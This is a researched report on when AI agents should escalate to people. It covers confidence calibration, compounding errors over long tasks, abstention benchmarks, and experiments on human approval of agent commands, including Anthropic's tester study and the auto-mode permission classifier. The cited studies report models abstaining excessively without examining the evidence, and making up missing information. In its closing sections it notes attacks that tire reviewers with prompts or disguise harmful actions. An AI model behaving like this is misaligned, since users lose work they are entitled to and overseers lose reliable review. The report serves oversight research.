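3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for the small number of cases.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop when the upper bound goes over the limit. Use the last threshold that passed.

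Suppose 200 cases are above a threshold and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, but the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At the next lower threshold, 20 of 250 cases are wrong. The observed rate of 8% is still under the limit, but the upper bound is nearly 11%, so the method rejects this threshold and keeps the previous one.

Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 random divisions of their data into labelled cases and test cases. On judgments about summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, their method met the target in 90.8% of runs, as expected from the statistics, and covered 56% of cases. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever it reported at least 90% confidence met the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases, with no allowance for chance, succeeded in 47.5% of runs with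 the same model.

Stricter targets for agreement with people left more cases for human review. When GPT-4 judged every pair of chatbot answers, it agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 80%, the system judged 78% of the pairs, and with a target of 85%, it judged 61%. The system tried cheaper models first and used GPT-4 only when their confidence was low. People also disagreed with one another more on the pairs it escalated, so some of these cases have no clear answer, and the human reviewer will be less reliable on them too.

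These models are now old, but the method works with any model that gives a confidence score. It would work for a refund agent if the shop had labelled decisions to calibrate it with. The guarantee covers the average error rate across accepted cases, so it could hold even if the agent got most warranty claims wrong, as long as warranty claims were rare. A $40 mistake and a $900 mistake also count equally. A company could set separate thresholds for different kinds of case, but it would need labelled examples of each.

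The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. But the questions came from the same website, and nobody was trying to fool the judge. A new refund policy, a new product line or a fraudster who has learned what the agent finds convincing could change the cases much more.

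A model can be confidently wrong about cases unlike its training data, so one precaution is to add a separate check that flags such cases. When Yu and colleagues moved a system with this kind of check to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case for review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. The check correctly detected that conditions had changed, but it could not identify which new cases were safe to automate.

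### Why step-by-step thresholds mislead in long tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, so the whole task can be unlikely to succeed even when the agent is highly confident in each step. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all steps are correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%, for a 50-step task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that this chance falls below half at 69 steps, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts it at 36.6% for 100 steps.

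The $4 and $200 example gave a threshold of 98%. If the shop applied that threshold to each step of a 50-step task, an agent that was 98% reliable at each step could pass every check and still complete only 36% of tasks without an error. To complete 98% of tasks without an error, it would have to be about 99.96% reliable at each step. Similarly, if the agent stopped to ask someone at 2% of its steps, chosen independently, it would interrupt someone during 64% of tasks.

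*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that once a model's accuracy per step is high, a small improvement greatly increases the length of task it can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step extends the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

An agent is more likely to make an error when its previous step was wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled each step that agents took as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The earlier errors may themselves cause the later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues planted wrong outputs in a model's history, and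 its later accuracy fell.

Because of this clustering, the simple formula can underestimate how many runs are free of errors. In a chain with the software-engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 9% of 50-step runs would contain no errors, but with clustering about 22% would. A run that goes wrong, however, is likely to contain several related mistakes, so the agent's confidence in a later step may depend on an earlier error that it has not noticed.

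An error need not ruin the task if the agent finds and fixes it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*'s model of long tasks, long-run success depends mainly on how often the agent detects errors and recovers from them. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven when no error message flagged it.

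Models can complete very long tasks under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate agent and used voting to choose between several answers. But the puzzle has a known strategy and one correct move at each step, which a support ticket usually lacks.

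Just before a refund agent sends money, its confidence should be the probability that every step leading to the refund is correct. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order at the start, the refund request may still match that order perfectly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examined failed runs in software engineering and computer use and found that the last step looked correct in 84.1% of them. A threshold based only on the final tool call would miss many of these failures, so an approval gate before the refund should recheck the customer, the order and the policy as well as the amount.

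Escalating before the agent reaches that gate can also be worthwhile. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a weaker model that can hand its task to a stronger one at any point. Suppose the stronger model is right 95% of the time, a handover costs $4 and an error costs $200. At the end of the task, the weaker model should hand over if its chance of success is below 93%. If finishing would cost another $2 in computing, the threshold rises to 94%, because handing over early saves that $2. This simple version ignores the chance that the next few steps will show whether the weaker model is on the right track. The paper's fuller version includes this and still produces a threshold, but one that changes during the task.

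## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A confidence threshold is useful only if the shop has a trustworthy estimate of the probability that each refund is right.

Besides calibration, a useful confidence score needs *discrimination*, meaning right decisions tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and scores every one at 90% is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer cannot use its scores to choose which refunds to check. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

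Calibration is the easier property to fix. If past refunds that the model scored at 95% were right only 80% of the time, the shop can convert every 95% to 80%. The conversion doesn't change which cases rank highest, so it can't help the shop tell wrong refunds from right ones if both score equally high.

### Four ways to get a score

A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Engineers can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or measure how widely probability is spread across the alternatives, which is called entropy. Both take little extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities. But these probabilities depend on the wording as well as the content, and a model can give a high probability to a false statement. Shaikh therefore treats entropy only as evidence from which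 to learn a probability of success.

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, but the estimates are often inflated or crude. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models chains of arithmetic that sometimes contained a planted error. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly chose one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Token probabilities did little better at revealing the planted errors, with AUROCs of 0.70 or less.

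Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. One version, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Five answers cost about five times as much as one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, so a check for agreement would have caught the problem. But when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model always answered 2 or 3 instead of 1, so at least five of the ten answers agreed on the same wrong number. Repetition is also awkward for agents, because each attempt needs its own sandbox to prevent an action such as a refund from being carried out several times.

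The fourth method is to train a separate predictor on past cases that people or tests have labelled as successes or failures. The predictor takes little compute to run, but the labels can be expensive. In Shaikh's analysis, the upper limit on the extra loss from an imperfect predictor shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving the limit takes four times as many runs. A predictor can also learn the wrong thing. Goel and colleagues trained one on the models' internal activity. It detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, which is the prediction an approval gate needs.

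| Method | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none, if the provider reveals them | Likely wording can be false |
| Asking for a number | A few tokens | Inflated scores, few distinct values |
| Agreement across answers | One full run per extra answer | The same mistake recurs |
| Trained predictor | Labelled past cases | Fails on new kinds of case |

Engineers can also combine methods or have a second model score the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) offers a set of such scorers.

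### Why models guess

Some wrong answers follow from the way models learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. It may still be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, because this training penalises probabilities that don't match the text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

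Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

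They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. For a target of 90%, an error loses nine points. A model with an 85% chance of being right would average 0.85 − 0.15 × 9, or −0.5 points, by answering, so it should abstain and score zero. This is the same rule as the escalation threshold. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and an error loses 1/(1 − *t*), and one minus the ratio of the first loss to the second is *t*.

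Models also have to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given. For example, an owner might ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked essential details, and others had a false premise, no known answer or an answer that had changed since the model's training.

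Model size had almost no effect on how often models correctly abstained from answering. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstention by 24% on average compared with the same models without that training. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In one case, a model made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems without indicating this in their answers.

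A system prompt that described when to abstain helped and caused few needless abstentions. Training can also change when a model abstains. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one training example is enough to do this in a reasoning model, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention. Tests also need answerable questions, to reveal needless abstentions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluated a model trained to answer "I don't know" on a mix of unanswerable prompts (44.7%) and answerable ones.

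### Current models

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Newer models know more and abstain more, although they differ greatly in when they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalize declining to answer. Scores can range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, after the testers had removed questions that had become too easy.

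Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. The equivalent figure for Gemini 4 Carbon was 4%. A low figure doesn't make a model useful, because this measure ignores how often the model is right. The very small LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest figures, at 8%.

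The drawback of caution is clearer in *FinCutBench* (2026), which tested financial knowledge with multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it could also choose "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as cautious, abstaining 87.4% of the time, but was right on only 75.6% of the rest. A high abstention rate therefore does not guarantee that the remaining answers are safe to act on.

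GPT-6 Astra also withheld many answers that would have been right. That may be a good trade if an error costs 50 times as much as a review, but a poor one if both cost about the same.

Models sometimes abstain without examining the available evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about land changes in satellite images. When the evidence was insufficient, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. On questions that required recognising something in an image, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.2%. GPT-6 Astra usually abstained after about two tool calls, mostly without viewing an image. It abstained on 25 of these questions in all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

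In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested whether a model's decision to abstain depends on the question. They gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically clear increase, of about 11 points each.

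A model that doesn't know an Arctic finding has good reason to abstain in both versions, so not all of the abstentions were mistakes. But the differences between models were much larger than the effect of removing the answer. A company that switches models should expect its escalation rate to change and measure it again.

### From confidence to a decision

A model also has to use its confidence sensibly when deciding whether to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models, two each from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted real decisions people had made: whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth dataset, about ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as an additional check.

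Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. It usually also received a statistic indicating how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers then estimated each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

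The implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, which means the fitted trend predicted escalation in more than half of cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold.

The researchers then withheld the statistic and inferred from each model's escalation rate how accurate the model assumed it was. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Large errors could cancel out in a model's average. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

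Next, the researchers restored the statistic and penalized an error four times as heavily as an escalation. A model should therefore escalate when the accuracy for that type of case was below 75%. They tested two models, varying whether the models were told the penalties and how much they reasoned.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B, correct decisions | GPT-5-mini, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
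| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely helped unless it could also reason about them. A company can cheaply try both stating the costs and allowing reasoning, but even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Further training appeared to solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost perfect decisions, even on the film dataset, which they had left out of training.

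But the prompt had given the model its accuracy, which a company usually doesn't know. Without that figure, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan data. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% overstates how well the model did, because it is an average over six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The threshold is 50% at a ratio of 2 and at least 87.5% at ratios of 8 or more, and in most of those cases a made-up accuracy estimate of 80% leads to the right decision. The estimate matters most at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%. At that ratio, the model made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time, while a coin toss would average 50%.

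Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that the main obstacle was models' poor estimates of their own chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Models that increased their profits did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and improved little at telling which ones they could complete.

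### Predicting whether a whole task will succeed

The outcome of a whole task is harder to judge than a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
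|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not make the model better at telling successes from failures and may have made it worse, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one task where the code failed, the copy of the model that saw only the assignment correctly identified the main difficulty and estimated a 45% chance of success, while the copy that saw the finished code found it plausible and estimated 82%.

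Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%. An approval gate that accepted work at 70% confidence or higher would therefore have missed failures 62% of the time. Agreement between models was a poor sign that a prediction was correct. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

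Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success reduced the share of failed tasks given an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost per check from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered estimates for successes and failures about equally. Adjusting the original estimates using past results would have improved calibration without the extra review. The prompt seemed to help the other two models tell successes from failures, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

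Changes in a model's confidence during a task were also a poor guide to whether it would succeed, so a company would be unwise to rely on them as a warning. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell on 97% of tasks as the work progressed, but by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ partly because Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy.

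Stronger models seem less overconfident, at least in a more recent comparison. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

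Small models can also fail to recognise their failures afterwards. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 as successful.

Training on the outcomes of whole tasks can improve an agent's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent attempt each task several times and state its confidence *c* at every step. In the main version, each step earned a reward based on

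1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that reports 90% and then fails earns 0.19, while one that reports 20% and fails earns 0.96. On average, the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success.

In a simulated household, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of that gain came from the agent learning that success was rare and lowering its average confidence from 48% to 16% or less. The agent also became better at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail. But it did not clearly improve at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones, although there were some signs of improvement in a second environment. A refund agent with the same limitation might learn that warranty claims often go wrong without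 noticing that it has just misread one.

### What a self-reported score can support

When a model's confidence scores partly separate successes from failures, a reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with the lowest-scoring cases. After Hathidara's training, early steps with confidence scores in the top 10% led to success 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 20% for early steps overall. However, more than a third of those high-confidence steps still ended in failure, so the scores would be a poor basis for skipping review.

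Low confidence is also a good reason for an agent to ask a question. If the refund agent is unsure whether a kettle was faulty, it can ask the customer for a photograph, reread the policy or escalate. A needless question does little harm, and the shop's other checks still apply if the agent fails to ask a necessary one. Encouragingly, *EarthRecord* found that most models reliably recognised when the evidence was insufficient.

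High confidence should not be enough to authorise an expensive action. Large refunds call for a confidence threshold close to 100%, but scores in that range can be especially misleading. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, only about 20% of tasks succeeded when Gemini 3 Pro estimated a chance of success close to 100%. Hathidara likewise found that among the steps with the highest confidence scores, a higher score did not reliably mean a higher chance of success. Fraud makes the problem worse, because a lie that leads the agent to approve a refund will probably also raise its confidence.

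The shop therefore needs evidence from outside the model before it pays. For a $900 refund, it could require a warehouse scan confirming that the goods came back. It could send any claim without a scan to a person and use the agent's scores to rank those claims.

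## Do people catch errors when they are asked to approve?

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier threshold examples comes from an experiment in which people approved or refused an agent's commands.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this question. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

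The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, the model that checks permissions in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
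|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could block a command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. A company that already had the classifier would therefore catch 0.6 percentage points more by also asking a person to approve every command.

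The gain is small partly because testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where they could have helped most. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it caught. The same commands seem to have been hard for both, so a company cannot calculate the combined protection of the two checks by assuming that their mistakes are independent.

It also matters who makes the final decision. If the classifier had only flagged commands and testers had then decided as they did in the experiment, this arrangement would have stopped only the 137 commands that both caught, or 13.0%. A warning would presumably make testers look harder, so the real figure should be higher, but they could still approve commands that the classifier had correctly flagged.

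Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Someone who clicks quickly is more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt than someone who reads each one, so some of the decline may come from that difference rather than fatigue.

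The testers were not working on their own systems and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. The experiment tested only whether reviewers caught an obviously dangerous command among ordinary ones, so it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a subtle bug or a refund to the wrong customer. Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in these sessions, so the comparison covers only the dangerous commands they missed.

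Anthropic was also justifying a product change. Before the company had published its evaluations, Anthropic's Cat Wu said that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools. These objections could not easily reverse a gap of 800 commands to six. But the comparison is with how people typically click through approvals, and careful review may be much better. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

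People do much better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The players and commands also differed, but much of the gap is probably because the testers' threat was rare and unexpected.

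That alertness also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

### What users approve and reject

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about preference, such as wanting a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch errors. It does suggest that people read and object when a decision is large enough to merit attention and they can understand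 it.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about a percentage point a week. Some of these rules cover every shell command. Others cover any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can issue the same commands. Anthropic reports 5% for the first kind and 43% for the second, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

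*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information for them to judge the action. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Incident reports leave out cases where a reviewer prevented the harm, so they cannot show how often review fails.

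Practitioners describe the same habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice their attention slipping.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

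### How experienced users supervise agents

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic found in a February 2026 study of agent autonomy that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

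Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. It could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The reasons for interrupting fit both explanations. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, and interrupting can't undo an irreversible command that has already run.

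The agent can also stop to ask the person for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. An agent will not ask about the mistakes it makes confidently, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

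Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The tester experiment supports that advice, but both studies come from Anthropic, which sells agents and benefits when they run longer.

### Why attention fails

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied operators who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Earlier experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults and that automatic alarms must do it. Making operators log readings doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as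 they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Two effects can make people miss errors when they approve an agent's actions. *Approval fatigue* is paying less attention after many prompts. *Automation bias* is accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even the first prompt. Fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work.

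*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how people supervise automated systems and found that people become complacent when their own tasks compete with the automation for attention. Developers are in this position whenever a permission prompt interrupts their coding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. An approval prompt always presents the agent's decision first.

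Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a machine that the company installed because it makes better decisions than people do. If the operator cannot tell which decisions are right, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The operator's skills also fade without practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents will likewise gradually lose the expertise they need to judge the agents' work. They support this with research on other uses of AI, but their position paper does not test people who approve agents' actions.

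Attackers may exploit these weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks that wear reviewers out with approval prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Fewer and larger decisions

If reviewers' attention is limited, a company should presumably ask for their approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has already approved 300 harmless actions. The second reviewer nominally provides more oversight but is more likely to approve a malicious action.

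The most direct test of asking people for approval less often did not find that they caught more errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

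| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to tire, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to the fiftieth prompt of a working day. Some participants may also have approved unrequested actions because they wanted them, since a traveller might welcome the insurance.

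The rules did poorly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. Yet they felt as much in control as the other groups did. A company that lets users write their own permission rules should check what those rules block.

In Yan's study, the model correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants for approval, and they approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, and a clear warning might have led participants to reject more. For the most serious actions, it is safer to block the action unless the user takes a deliberate step to override the block. In auto mode, for instance, Claude Code never approves sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do so must leave that mode or run the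 command personally.

An agent can ask for approval less often without leaving all the checking to the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end with several checks along the way, as 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. A mathematical model set the checkpoints by balancing time spent checking against time spent redoing work when a mistake was found late. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. This suggests that a few well-placed checks can save time, but the experiment did not test whether people would notice a dangerous action.

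### Plans before commands

Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that users take plans seriously, but they may still approve a bad plan that looks sensible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people who used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved as needed while it was carried out. However, users could trust a plan too much because it looked plausible.

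An agent may also depart from a good plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. Approving a plan is therefore safer if software enforces it. If a reviewer approves a $40 refund on one order, the payment system can reject any other amount or order, and the agent would need a new approval to change either. This design is reasonable, but these studies have not tested it.

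### Exceptions before routine

Companies can also let automated checks handle routine actions and send people only those that are unfamiliar, high in consequence or low in confidence, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. OpenAI reports that its coding agent stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often when a second agent reviews requests.

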